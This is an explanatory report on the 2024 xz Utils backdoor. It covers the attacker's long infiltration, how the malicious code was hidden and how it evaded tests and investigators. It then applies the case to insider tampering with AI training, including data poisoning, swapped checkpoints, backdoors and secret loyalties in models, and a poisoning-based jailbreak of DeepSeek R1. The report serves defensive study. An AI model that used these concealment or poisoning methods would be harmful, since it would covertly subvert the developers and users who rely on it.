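# The 2024 xz Utils backdoor and what it predicts about insider tampering at AI developers

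## The software, its maintainers and the AI training process

xz Utils is a compression package found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan made helpful contributions to it for more than two years and became one of its two maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes and publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a release containing a backdoor, which is hidden functionality that gives its author access or control. On the targeted Linux systems, it let the attacker run any command on a server without logging in. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release, after wondering why logins took half a second longer than they should. By then the compromised versions had reached mainly pre-release editions of Linux.

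The programmer Russ Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, describes the xz backdoor as apparently the first serious known supply chain attack on widely used open source software. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. The xz backdoor is a single case, and people know about it because it failed. Otto Kekäläinen (2025), in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?*, asks whether similar backdoors remain undetected in other packages. The same question applies to companies that train AI models, where a patient insider would tamper with a model's training instead of a program's code. It is unclear how much one exposed case can teach us about long infiltrations elsewhere, especially in AI development.

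### xz Utils and Lasse Collin

xz Utils makes files smaller. Typical files come out about 30 per cent smaller than with gzip, an older and very common compressor, according to XZ Utils' README file. The package has two main parts. One is xz, a command that a person types. The other is liblzma, a library, which is to say a body of code that other programs load so that their authors need not write their own. XZ Utils' documentation for liblzma describes it as a general-purpose compression library and names one person, Lasse Collin, as the developer and maintainer of the whole package.

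Collin designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008 with some help from others, and it spread into software archives and Linux kernel images. He maintained the project largely alone and without pay. In June 2022, when people on the project's mailing list complained about slow progress, he answered that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care for the project, and reminded them that it was "an unpaid hobby project". Some of those complaints were probably part of the campaign that won Jia Tan a position as maintainer. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan had commit access, which is permission to change a project's code without another person merging the change.

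Jia Tan had access only to what the project kept on GitHub, a commercial site that hosts code. Only Collin ever had access to the project's own website and server, according to Collin's statement *xz backdoor* (2024). But the project published its releases on GitHub, so Jia Tan's access was enough to distribute the backdoor. Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored releases, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

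### From the repository to a running server

Open source code reaches a server in stages, each controlled by different people. Contributors propose changes to the repository, a public, version-controlled store of the project's source files where anyone can read each change and the name attached to it. When the maintainers think the code is ready, one of them packs it into an archive called the release tarball, signs it cryptographically and publishes it. Distributions, such as Debian and Fedora, are organisations that build and ship complete Linux systems from many projects. Their packagers download the tarball, add packaging instructions and sometimes their own modifications (patches), and compile the result. Servers then install the finished program with their ordinary updates.

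Debian moves new versions of software through an "unstable" edition and a "testing" edition before they can enter a stable release. Version 5.6.0 of xz came out on 24 February 2024, entered unstable two days later and reached testing on 5 March. The process did not require anyone to approve the code line by line.

A tarball often differs from the repository it is made from. Kekäläinen explains that projects may remove test data to save space, or add documentation and version information. The xz tarball also contains a sizeable amount of ready-made build configuration, which is typical of older build tools. *Re: Sourceware mitigating and preventing the next xz-backdoor* (Eigler, 2024) quotes a developer who points out that the tools known as Autotools add many files that are not in the repository, whereas newer tools simply take a snapshot of it. An extra file in an xz tarball was therefore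 not unusual. Jia Tan put the part that set off the backdoor only in the tarball, so someone who carefully read the whole repository would still have missed it.

Checking the signature would not have exposed the backdoor either. A valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key signed the file, and Jia Tan was authorised to publish xz releases and signed them with his own key. Signature checks can catch an outsider who replaces the file on a download site, but not an authorised publisher who inserts malicious code before signing.

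Debian's packaging process has a similar gap. By Kekäläinen's count, about 93 per cent of Debian's source packages have a packaging repository on Debian's own code-hosting site, but Debian has no system that forces the contents of those repositories to match what a packager uploads. Some projects have since narrowed the gap between their own repositories and release tarballs. From version 9.8, released in July 2024, the developers of the remote-login software OpenSSH store the automatically generated files in the repository branch for each release, so that branch and tarball should match exactly (OpenSSH, *release 9.8*, 2024).

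### Why a login server loaded a compression library

The attacker's target was sshd, the part of OpenSSH that runs on a server and lets people log in remotely. According to OpenBSD's manual page *sshd*, the program normally starts when the machine boots and creates a new copy of itself for each connection. That copy handles encryption, checks who is connecting and runs their commands. Some of this work has to happen before the person connecting has proved who they are, which makes sshd an excellent place for an intruder to be.

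OpenSSH does not use liblzma, the xz Utils compression library, directly. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the connection through systemd, the software that starts and supervises background services on most Linux systems. systemd can hold back other services until sshd, the OpenSSH login server, reports that it is ready. Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions patched sshd to send this report with a function from systemd's library, libsystemd, which depended on liblzma. When a program starts, Linux loads the libraries it needs and any libraries those depend on, so the patched sshd loaded liblzma too. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not patch sshd in this way, so the backdoor could not reach it on those systems.

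Colin Watson, who maintains Debian's OpenSSH package, had merged the libsystemd patch on the principle that developers should not rewrite what a good library already does. Four days after the disclosure, Watson (2024) wrote in *Debian openssh option review* that the compromise had seemed sensible, but that Debian had apparently landed "on the wrong side of history". OpenSSH's own developers had kept libsystemd out because of its size and incompatible licences, according to a comment that Quaresma quoted in a patch for the Yocto Project, a toolkit for building custom Linux systems. They added that after recent events they would never depend on it.

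The link was easy to cut. On 3 April Watson uploaded a version of sshd that no longer used libsystemd, as he noted in *Re: xz backdoor* (2024), and OpenSSH 9.8 included a small implementation of the ready message that needs no outside library. On 5 March, before anyone had reported the backdoor, systemd's developers had already merged a change that removed liblzma from libsystemd. Cox thinks this change would have defeated the attack. Each decision in the chain was sensible on its own, but together they made remote login to a great many servers depend on one man's hobby project. The attacker had evidently traced the whole chain, but it is much less clear that any defender had.

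### Intruders, employees who turn, and Jia Tan

Security work usually divides attackers into outsiders and insiders. Outsiders have no authorized access, so they must steal a password or exploit a flaw to get in. Strong access controls and monitoring for suspicious access help defend against them.

An employee who turns against their employer is a different problem, because their access is legitimate and they may have had no harmful intention for a background check to find when they were hired. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers roughly 1,100 insiders. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14.0 per cent of them, and 21.3 per cent had colluded with someone outside. Most of the cases therefore had no recorded outside recruiter, though the data include only insiders who were caught.

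Jia Tan was an outsider who became an insider, and seems to have sought the position to abuse it. There are two other possible explanations. Someone may have broken into an honest maintainer's computer. Freund considered this in the first report but thought it less likely, because Jia Tan had been active for weeks and had discussed the supposed "fixes" on several mailing lists. Alternatively, Jia Tan may have started as an honest contributor and become malicious later. The accounts that pressed Collin in 2022 to hand over control, which Cox thinks were probably fakes, are evidence against this. If they were sock puppets (false identities that make one actor look like several independent people), the plan was already under way about twenty months before the backdoor appeared.

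This matters for AI companies because the usual definition of an insider excludes Jia Tan. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines insider threats as employees with legitimate access who may be recruits of a foreign intelligence service, ideologues or people with a grievance. It rates them a moderately likely source of tampering with AI systems, behind states, but notes that the categories overlap when a state recruits a company's staff. Jia Tan was not an employee of the xz project and had no interview, contract or place on a payroll, and Collin could judge only the work. Patient insider tampering means earning or holding a trusted position for a long time in order to secretly alter what one is trusted with. At a company that hires its staff, anyone attempting it would first have to get through an interview, a contract and payroll.

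### How a model is trained, and who can change it

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. The weights are learned from data rather than written by hand. The data, code, machines and people that produce the released model make up the training pipeline.

Developers begin by collecting text and code, much of it from the public internet, and filtering out what they do not want. In pre-training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in this material. The resulting model contains a lot of information but is a poor assistant, so developers shape its behaviour in post-training. This uses smaller and mostly private datasets, such as examples of good answers and people's ratings of the model's own answers. Throughout training, developers save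 snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints. They evaluate the promising ones and release one by putting it on the servers that customers use or by publishing the file.

How much an outsider can do depends heavily on the step. With a few inferences added, Banerjee and Aarne's account comes to this:

| Step | Someone outside the company | Someone inside with access |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Can publish text or code that the developer may collect; a data supplier can alter what it sells | Can add, edit or remove stored examples |
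| Filtering | Can write material meant to slip past filters, without seeing them | Can read the filters, weaken them or replace them |
| Pre-training | Has no direct access | Can change the training code, the settings and the data that the run uses |
| Post-training | Can sometimes influence the ratings that chatbot users give | Can change the example answers and the ratings |
| Checkpoints | Has no direct access | Can swap a saved model for an altered one |
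| Evaluation | Can test the model after release | Can influence which tests the company runs, and learn what they miss |
| Release | Has no direct access | Can influence which checkpoint goes out, and with what standing instructions |

An outsider who breaks in moves to the right-hand column, of course, for as long as nobody notices.

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data to plant a behaviour in the model. Outsiders can do this, but not reliably. Banerjee and Aarne call it "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot know whether the examples will get through the filters or have the intended effect. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator succeeded by placing malicious text in public code repositories that were used to train R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, after which users could bypass the model's safety restrictions.

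An insider's advantage looks largest in post-training. The datasets are small, outsiders mostly cannot alter them, and someone who can read the filters can write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that companies vet this data less strictly than data from the internet, because people expect poisoning from strangers online more than from colleagues. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what happened at xz, where Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor among test files that nobody was likely to review carefully.

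Tampering with the weights directly is cruder. Random changes sharply increase the model's prediction error, which developers would notice if they record it at each checkpoint. Replacing a checkpoint with one that the attacker has secretly trained elsewhere is harder to detect from the model's performance. To guard against this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints and checksums, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes. A checksum can show that the released model is the one that came out of training, but not that nobody tampered with the training, just as the signatures on the xz releases did not show that the code was safe. Reproducible builds are a partial remedy for software. They produce bit-for-bit the same program from the same source, so others can check it. Training runs do not normally repeat exactly, and an auditor who cannot reproduce a run may struggle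 to rule out tampering.

### Integrity and theft

Much of the discussion about securing AI models concerns theft of the weights. Theft breaches confidentiality, the secrecy of the information, but the original model still works as before. Integrity is freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. An attacker can breach it without taking anything, and the harm reaches people who use the genuine model from the genuine supplier. The xz Utils attack was entirely on integrity, since the source code was public and there was nothing to steal.

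Theft and tampering also need different defences. A company can make a huge file of weights hard to steal by limiting how much data leaves its network, but this doesn't stop an engineer from editing a few hundred training examples in place. The research organisation RAND has published a threat model and a framework of defences for theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering, which they argue has had much less attention.

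Attacks on a model's integrity can be divided into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model may have a backdoor in the AI sense, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions, such as a certain phrase in the user's request. It may instead have a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, which needs no trigger phrase. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, but a backdoor can stay inactive during them. It is also harder to extract than a software backdoor. Once Freund suspected liblzma, he and others could extract the injected code and start reading it, whereas poisoned training data leaves no separate piece of code in the finished model, only weights that differ slightly from what they would otherwise have been.

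## October 2021 to January 2024: how the attacker became a trusted maintainer

On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a patch to the xz development mailing list. The patch added a file of formatting settings for text editors and had no effect on the finished program. A month later Jia Tan sent a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds. On 7 February 2022 Collin merged a commit from Jia Tan's email address for the first time, a small change that made liblzma check for missing values. Cox, whose *Timeline of the xz open source attack* is the source of most of the dates, thinks these early patches seem fine even in retrospect.

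*Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) dates the creation of Jia Tan's GitHub account to January 2021, nine months before the first xz patch. In November 2021 Jia Tan submitted a change that looks worse than that patch, to libarchive, a library for reading archive files. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (Boehs, 2024) reports that the description mentioned only some added error text, but that the change also replaced a safe printing function with an unsafe one and was merged without discussion. Collin had no particular reason to look at it. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, call it the first suspicious commit but are not sure that it had anything to do with xz.

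### Two months of complaints

On 19 April 2022 Jia Tan sent another harmless patch to the list. Three days later someone called Jigar Kumar complained that it had not been merged: "Patches spend years on this mailing list." By then Collin had merged four of Jia Tan's patches.

On 19 May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz, which Collin also looked after, still had a maintainer. Collin replied the same day and apologised for being slow. He wrote, "It's clear that my resources are too limited", and added that Jia Tan had been helping him off-list and might have a bigger role in the future.

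The messages then became harsher. On 7 June Kumar told Ens that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer" and that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin denied the next day that he had lost interest, in the message that mentioned his mental health and called xz an unpaid hobby. On 14 June Kumar wrote, "Right now you choke your repo." On 21 June Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health but wrote that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over either the C version or the Java version. The next day Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?"

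*A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (2024), an essay that goes through the thread message by message, points out that neither of them offered to do any work. Collin explained that he had wanted a co-maintainer for a long time, but that this person would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest in xz in particular. Jia Tan seemed to have all of these. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was in progress.

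The messages and their dates are on the public record. The claim that Kumar and Ens were sock puppets is an inference, though a good one. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked stolen data. Boehs noticed that the two addresses had a similar format, a name followed by a number. Both people also wanted the same thing, which was what the attacker needed. But an honest user who makes a new address for a mailing list leaves just as little trace, and *A Microcosm* presents this kind of nagging as entirely normal in open source. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) looked for connections between the accounts and found no direct links. Ens also posted to the list again in March 2024, with ordinary questions about the speed of the Java version.

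Bruce Schneier writes in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens are "not real names," but the evidence supports little more than Cox's more cautious "seems likely."

The effect of the complaints is harder to judge. Collin mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, nearly three weeks before anyone on the list demanded a new maintainer. Kumar had already complained about the April patch, but Collin was evidently thinking about promoting his helper before the worst of the pressure. Jia Tan began committing directly six months after the last of the 2022 complaints. The pressure may have sped up a decision that Collin would have made anyway, or it may have stopped him from waiting for someone he knew better. Collin has said that he is writing an article about how the backdoor got into the releases, but he has declined to estimate when it will be ready.

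### The powers that came with the job

After June 2022 Jia Tan began to answer questions on the list with some authority, and in September posted the plan for version 5.4.0. The formal powers came one at a time:

| Date | What happened | What Jia Tan could now do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Collin replaced his own address for bug reports with one that reached both of them | Read reports of flaws as they arrived |
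| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merged a batch of commits directly | Change the code without waiting for Collin |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan built and tagged version 5.4.2 | Decide what went into a release tarball |
| 20 March 2023 | Jia Tan became the contact for OSS-Fuzz | Receive the bugs that Google's tests found, and influence what they tested |
| 19 January 2024 | Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub | Edit the page where people look for xz |

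OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that finds bugs in important open source programs by running them on huge amounts of odd and malformed input. According to Lins and colleagues, Collin personally approved the change of contact there and confirmed to Google that Jia Tan was an official co-maintainer. The website move probably needed his help too, since he controlled the domain name. Przymus and Durieux traced the move to a request from a GitHub user who, unlike nearly everyone else active on the project at the time, had no credible history. The account may have been another sock puppet, but its lack of history is weak evidence.

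Distributions also came to trust Jia Tan. When Fedora updated its xz package to version 5.4.3 on 4 May 2023, it added Jia Tan's public key, which is used to check signatures, as Björn Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list after the disclosure. No one has mentioned any independent evidence that Fedora's packagers had about Jia Tan. They had Collin's judgement, and they could reasonably assume that the maintainer of xz knew who should publish it.

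Some of the dates are uncertain. Przymus and Durieux put Jia Tan's first release on 13 December 2022, three months earlier than Cox does. They also write that Jia Tan created the project's GitHub organisation on 12 December, whereas Cox writes that Jia Tan was added to it on 28 October. The release dates may differ because they date different events, such as announcing a version and building it. The disagreement about the organisation matters more, because whoever creates one owns it and can decide who else joins.

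By Cox's dates, Jia Tan made the first direct commits 427 days after the first patch and added the hidden backdoor files 420 days after that, on 23 February 2024. The attacker therefore spent about 14 months earning the position and held it for about as long before adding the files.

Jia Tan could also have published a malicious release much sooner. Version 5.6.0, the first with the backdoor, came 343 days after version 5.4.2, and the releases in between seem to have been clean. *PSA*, a warning posted on the forum of the Julia programming language, records that Jia Tan signed version 5.4.6 on 26 January 2024 and that it had no known vulnerabilities. The backdoored release followed 29 days later. Jia Tan would have passed a one-year probation if Collin had imposed one starting with the first direct commits.

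Nobody outside the operation knows why the attacker waited. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker timed the release to fit the schedules of Red Hat and Debian. There was also a technical reason to wait, because in March 2023 xz did not yet contain a mechanism the finished backdoor would rely on.

### The Hans Jansen patches

That mechanism arrived on 22 June 2023, when someone using the name "Hans Jansen" sent two patches to make xz slightly faster. xz uses checksums known as CRCs to detect damaged data, and the patches let liblzma choose the fastest way to calculate them on each machine. They used a feature called the GNU indirect function, or ifunc, which lets a library contain several versions of a function. A small piece of code called the resolver picks one while the program is starting.

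This is a normal use of ifunc. But a resolver runs very early, before the system locks certain tables of function addresses against changes, and the backdoor later took advantage of this to redirect a function in the login server. The patches themselves contained nothing harmful. Collin, who knew the code best, went through them closely enough to rewrite parts of them, and Jia Tan merged the final version.

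On 7 July Jia Tan asked Google to switch off ifunc when OSS-Fuzz built xz, saying that ifunc did not work with a tool for detecting memory errors. Lins and colleagues accept that the incompatibility was real, and Cox thinks the request may have been innocuous in itself. But it also meant that Google would not test the part of xz that the attacker was going to use. An automatic check labelled the request "ready to merge" because Jia Tan had contributed to xz's setup there and was one of its listed contacts, an addition Collin had approved in March. Google then quickly approved the request. A security engineer at Google later explained that developers decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests.

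Jansen's account had almost no other activity. On the day of the disclosure, Richard Jones of Red Hat wrote that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were "almost certainly not real peoples' names", in a message that Jerry James quoted on a Fedora list. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the patches were a genuine improvement or part of the attack, but the patches could easily have been both. The strongest evidence against Jansen is that someone using that name asked Debian to adopt the backdoored version in March 2024. Nobody could have known that in June 2023, and a newcomer with one good idea for a speed improvement is not unusual in open source.

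### Was the good work different from an honest contributor's?

Przymus and Durieux made the most thorough study of what Jia Tan did. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. They labelled the discussions and code reviews by hand, and used a program to classify 91,263 changed lines as code, documentation, tests or translations.

Most of the lines Jia Tan changed were documentation and translation rather than source code. Line counts are a crude measure of work, since a long translation file can take little thought, and Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan used machine translation or copied from other projects. But the type of work also changed over time, and that finding does not depend on line counts. In 2022 Jia Tan mainly contributed code. In 2023 Jia Tan mostly did maintenance, such as work on translations, the build system and automated tests,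 and also announced releases and answered users. By then Jia Tan was more active with users than Collin was. Jia Tan began coding more again in early 2024. Przymus and Durieux say the campaign lasted 2.6 years, but the start and end dates they give, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are about 2.4 years apart.

Eight of Jia Tan's several hundred commits were malicious, all of them from 2024. Jia Tan's code reviews were reasonable even when the code was fairly complicated. Przymus and Durieux conclude that it is very hard to tell this record from that of an enthusiastic and honest contributor. However, they had no access to private conversations or the full history of the project's chat channel, which is a real gap because so much happened off-list. helsleym (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, suggested in *A backdoor in xz* that Jia Tan may have moved the work off-list to make it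 harder to audit, but two people working together would also be expected to email privately.

Nealon tested the question more directly by comparing Jia Tan with contributors to 19 other projects connected to systemd. In one test, Nealon looked for people who had merged their own pull requests (changes proposed on GitHub) without review by anyone else. Of 1,996 people who had submitted a pull request, 40 had done this. Nealon removed long-standing contributors and some special cases, which left four people: Jia Tan and three others who appeared legitimate.

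Jia Tan did not stand out even among these four. Jia Tan first merged an unreviewed pull request after 10 months and merged 24 in total. One of the honest contributors, who worked on a text-matching library called PCRE2, started after two months and merged 43. A second test looked for people who had written a large share of a project's commits in a short part of its history. Jia Tan had written 17.4 per cent of xz's commits and been active for 12.5 per cent of its history, a ratio of about 1.4, compared with about 1.5 for the PCRE2 contributor.

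Nealon thinks filters like these are useful for deciding whom to look at more closely, and these cut some two thousand people to four. But Nealon chose the criteria after the attack, from descriptions of what Jia Tan had done, so we would expect them to pick out Jia Tan. A patient attacker who has read the paper can also stay under the thresholds. Two facts that were not in the data seem to have separated the PCRE2 contributor from Jia Tan: the previous maintainer had met the contributor before handing over the project, and Nealon could confirm that the contributor worked for a large technology company.

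In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about spotting someone like Jia Tan from the record. Between January 2022 and June 2024, Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines each time a commit touched a file, against 47 for Collin. But that period includes the weeks of the backdoor, when Jia Tan's changes were largest, so the average exaggerates how unusual the earlier work was. Jia Tan made the malicious commits at odd hours, but had also made harmless ones at odd hours, for example in January 2023.

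Welsh and colleagues also sorted Jia Tan's GitHub posts by features such as sentence length and punctuation. The posts fell most neatly into two groups, one common in early 2023 and early 2024 and the other in mid-2023, which might mean that two people shared the account. But the clustering method will divide any collection of texts into groups, even if one person wrote them all, and people write differently when announcing a release than when answering a complaint. Mastronardi (2026) notes in *Half a Second* that nobody has identified the person or people behind the name.

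### Why it worked

The attacker benefited greatly from giving the project real help, because Jia Tan's results alone would have justified a promotion. Przymus and Durieux found 65 commits that thanked a contributor in the period after Collin accepted the first commit, compared with a median of 16 and a maximum of 49 in earlier years. Eight new people wrote to a mailing list that had previously had 29 active members. Collin had been falling behind, but now patches were being merged and users were getting answers.

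This is how most open source projects choose their maintainers, and Lins and colleagues compare it to cryptocurrencies that give the most influence to whoever has contributed the most. A determined group can easily contribute more than a single person can in their spare time, and an attacker with a budget can do more for a small project than any previous volunteer. xz had no other candidate, so in practice Collin could either accept Jia Tan or carry on alone while strangers told him he was failing.

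Collin also made the choice alone. No employer, foundation or second maintainer had to agree when he shared the bug reports, the commit access or the releases. GitHub can require another person to approve a change before it goes in, and Lins and colleagues suggest this as one defence. At xz that person would have been Collin, and checking everything Jia Tan wrote was a large part of the work he needed to hand off. If GitHub had required him to approve the test files in February 2024, he might have noticed something odd about them, but he would have been a tired volunteer reviewing a colleague who had by then been reliable for two years.

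## February and March 2024: how the backdoor was hidden and how it worked

Jia Tan divided the backdoor between two test files in the repository and an altered build script in the release tarball. Neither part worked without the other, and both were ordinary kinds of files for a project like xz.

### Two test files and a build script

A compression library has to handle damaged input safely, so its developers keep damaged and awkward files to test it with. xz had a directory of them long before Jia Tan arrived. According to the directory's README, which Cox quotes in *The xz attack shell script* (2024), many of the files were made by hand in a hex editor, a program for changing single bytes, so there was no better "source code" than the files themselves. A new test file would therefore not seem odd if it arrived without the program that had produced it.

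On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several test files. Two of them, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz (the corrupt file) and good-large_compressed.lzma (the large file), carried the backdoor. Freund wrote that version 5.6.0 did not use them in any test. But according to Collin's review notes on the website of his project, Tukaani, xz's test script ran a basic decompression test on any file added to the directory.

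The altered build script, build-to-host.m4, was one of the Autotools files that normally appear in a tarball but not in the repository. On 15 February Jia Tan added the file's name to the version-control system's ignore list. Lins and colleagues count this as an essential preparation because it kept the altered copy out of public view. Collin reviewed the change after the attack and still considered it correct.

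Jia Tan's copy also looked legitimate next to the standard one. It had a current copyright year, a higher version number (30 instead of 3) and a few obscure new lines that did not seem out of place. The higher number made the copy less likely to be replaced, because the tool that refreshes these files normally keeps whichever copy has the higher number.

Each xz release on GitHub included two automatic snapshots of the repository and four signed archives that the maintainer uploaded. Only the uploaded archives contained the altered script. Jia Tan had been building these archives for less time than Cox's dates suggest. Collin notes that he made and signed the ones for version 5.4.2 himself, and Jia Tan's archives in the 5.4 series began with 5.4.3. Collin has since checked Jia Tan's archives and found nothing malicious before 5.6.0.

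Work on the backdoor was under way by January 2024 at the latest. Collin dates the first commit that prepared for it to that month and describes the new code as very similar to the adjacent code for another kind of processor. On 11 January, Collin renamed one of xz's source files while tidying up. The finished backdoor looks for that file under its new name, but Cox assumes the attacker had been working on the code well before then and had to adapt it.

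### From the configure step to a finished library

Building xz from a tarball takes two main steps. The configure step examines the computer and writes a set of build instructions, called a Makefile, to suit it. The make step follows those instructions and turns the source code into a working library. The attack used both, in this order:

1. During the configure step, the altered build script searched the source directory for a file containing a short marker. Only the corrupt file had it, so the script did not need to mention that file by name.
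2. The script swapped four byte values in the corrupt file, which repaired the damage, and decompressed it with the ordinary xz program. The result was a short script, which ran immediately.
3. The short script decompressed the large file, threw away stretches of padding, undid a simple substitution cipher and decompressed what was left. This produced a much longer script.
4. The long script checked whether the computer and the build suited the attack. If they did not, it stopped without an error message.
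5. If they did, it added lines to the Makefile. It scattered them around the file and gave them names similar to those of their neighbours.
6. During the make step, the new lines ran the long script again. This time it extracted an object file, about 88,000 bytes of compiled machine code, from another part of the large file, where a stronger cipher protected it.
7. The long script compiled a slightly edited copy of one of xz's own source files, merged the object file into the result and let the build link everything into liblzma. Then it deleted its temporary files.

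xz normally calls a function named `__get_cpuid` to find out what the processor can do. Securelist's *XZ backdoor story*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, explains that the edited copy of the source file called `_get_cpuid` instead, with one underscore fewer, and that the object file supplied a function of that name. The function returned correct information about the processor, so the compression code kept working. If compiling or linking failed at any point, the script restored the original files.

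The distributions ran the attacker's code themselves when they compiled the package, so the attacker did not have to break into their build machines. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) attributes this to the lack of isolation between build phases, which let a script in the configure step read test data and change what the make step would link. The paper proposes a sandbox that separates the phases and shows that it would have kept this backdoor out of liblzma. That is a good result against a known attack, but an attacker who expected such a sandbox would presumably have looked for another way in.

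### The conditions, and how they hid the backdoor

The backdoor worked only if certain conditions held both when a distribution compiled xz and when sshd, the login server, started. Some of these conditions were technically necessary, while others mainly kept the backdoor away from people who might notice it.

| Stage | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Linux on x86-64, the usual processor type for servers | The machine code could run |
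| Build | The gcc compiler and the GNU linker | The build behaved as the script expected |
| Build | ifunc switched on | The code could start early; Google's test builds stayed clean |
| Build | A Debian or RPM package build | A developer who compiled xz by hand got a clean library |
| Start-up | The program is sshd, at its usual location | Other programs that loaded liblzma behaved normally |
| Start-up | No terminal type set | An sshd started by hand from a terminal seemed normal |
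| Start-up | No debugging settings, and no debugger that the code recognised | Common ways of investigating switched the backdoor off |

RPM is the package format of Fedora and Red Hat. Freund thought the package-build condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Someone who suspected xz would naturally download the source, compile it and test the result, and would have found nothing. The terminal condition had much the same effect. Programs started from a command line have a terminal type, which background services lack, so Freund at first saw no slowdown when he started sshd outside systemd.

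Securelist also found what appears to be a kill switch. The backdoor stopped if a variable with a long nonsensical name was set on the machine. The attacker could have used the switch to protect their own computers.

### What happened when sshd started

When a program starts on Linux, a component called the dynamic linker loads its libraries and fills in a table with the address of each library function the program uses. An intruder who can change that table can redirect the program, so distributions often set the linker to fill in the whole table at the start and then make it read-only. Some functions have several versions, and a small piece of code called an ifunc resolver picks which one to use. Under this protection, the linker runs every ifunc resolver before it locks the table. The backdoor ran at that point, while the table could still be changed. If a distribution had left out the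 setting that makes the linker fill in the table at the start, the long script added it to liblzma's build instructions.

liblzma had two resolvers, one for each type of checksum, and the script had altered both to call the false _get_cpuid. According to Freund, the first call did little except add one to a counter. The second call checked the environment and then searched the symbol tables in memory, which list the names and addresses of functions, for the ones the backdoor needed. The object file did not contain those names as readable text. It recognised them with a compact lookup structure called a trie, so an analyst who searched the file for telling words would have found none. The search was also slow, and that caused the delay at login which later gave the backdoor away.

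The linker processed liblzma before sshd itself, so when the backdoor first ran, the table entry that the attacker wanted to change was not there yet. The backdoor therefore registered itself with the linker's audit feature, which lets developers watch the linker at work. The linker then notified the backdoor of each function it found for sshd. When the linker reached RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor put its own address in the table and removed itself from the audit feature. The linker then locked the table, which protected the attacker's change.

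Bachmeyer (2024), in *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*, points out that ifunc is a security feature, since it lets the linker lock the table that holds function addresses. He is not sure the backdoor needed it, because libraries can run code at start-up in another way. He suspects that ifunc also served as a covert flag. Jia Tan had used ifunc's known problems as an excuse to ask Google to switch it off in OSS-Fuzz. The long script did nothing when ifunc was off, so Google's automatic tests never ran on a backdoored library. Bachmeyer's explanation of the motive is a guess, but the effect on Google's tests is certain from the script.

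### One private key

Despite its name, RSA_public_decrypt checks signatures. sshd calls it when someone tries to log in with RSA, a type of cryptographic key. One way to do this is to present a certificate, which in OpenSSH includes the public key of whoever signed it. OpenSSH checks the signature as soon as it reads the certificate, before deciding whether to trust the person logging in. Anyone who can connect can therefore make the server process a key they choose. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explained this in preliminary notes that Alexander Patrakov reposted in the discussion of Freund's report.

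The attacker would hide a command inside that key, in the large number that makes up most of it. The backdoor decrypted the command and checked that it carried a valid signature from one particular Ed448 key. Ed448 is a signature scheme in which a private key makes signatures and a matching public key can only check them. The library contained the public key, so anyone who analysed the backdoor could see how it checked commands but could not sign one.

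Securelist's *XZ backdoor: Hook analysis* describes how the attacker hid the public key by spreading it over 456 ordinary machine instructions, one bit in each. The backdoor reassembled the key while running. The attacker's commands were both encrypted and signed, but the encryption was much weaker than the signature because the decryption key came from the same public key. Someone who had analysed the library could therefore have read a captured command but could not have signed a new one.

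The signature also covered a fingerprint of the target server's key, so a command signed for one server would fail on any other. A newsletter by the grugq, a pseudonymous security researcher, passed on a finding that someone who captured a signed message could still reuse it on the same server without the private key. They would first have needed to capture a message from an attack, and nobody has reported an attack that used the backdoor.

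If a command was malformed or had the wrong signature, the backdoor passed the request to the real function and the login continued as usual. Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable scanner to find infected servers over the network. Defenders had to examine the files on each machine.

The later Securelist analysis found that the backdoor could both run commands and bypass the login, whereas Valsorda's notes had described only the first. The holder of the private key could run any command as any user, including root, the account with full control of the machine. They could also make sshd accept any password, or a false key, and log in normally. The backdoor could hide these logins by suppressing most of sshd's log messages and replacing the record of a successful login with one of a failed attempt. An administrator reading the logs would have seen only a stranger's failed login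 attempt, which is routine on servers connected to the internet.

### Five weeks of repairs and requests

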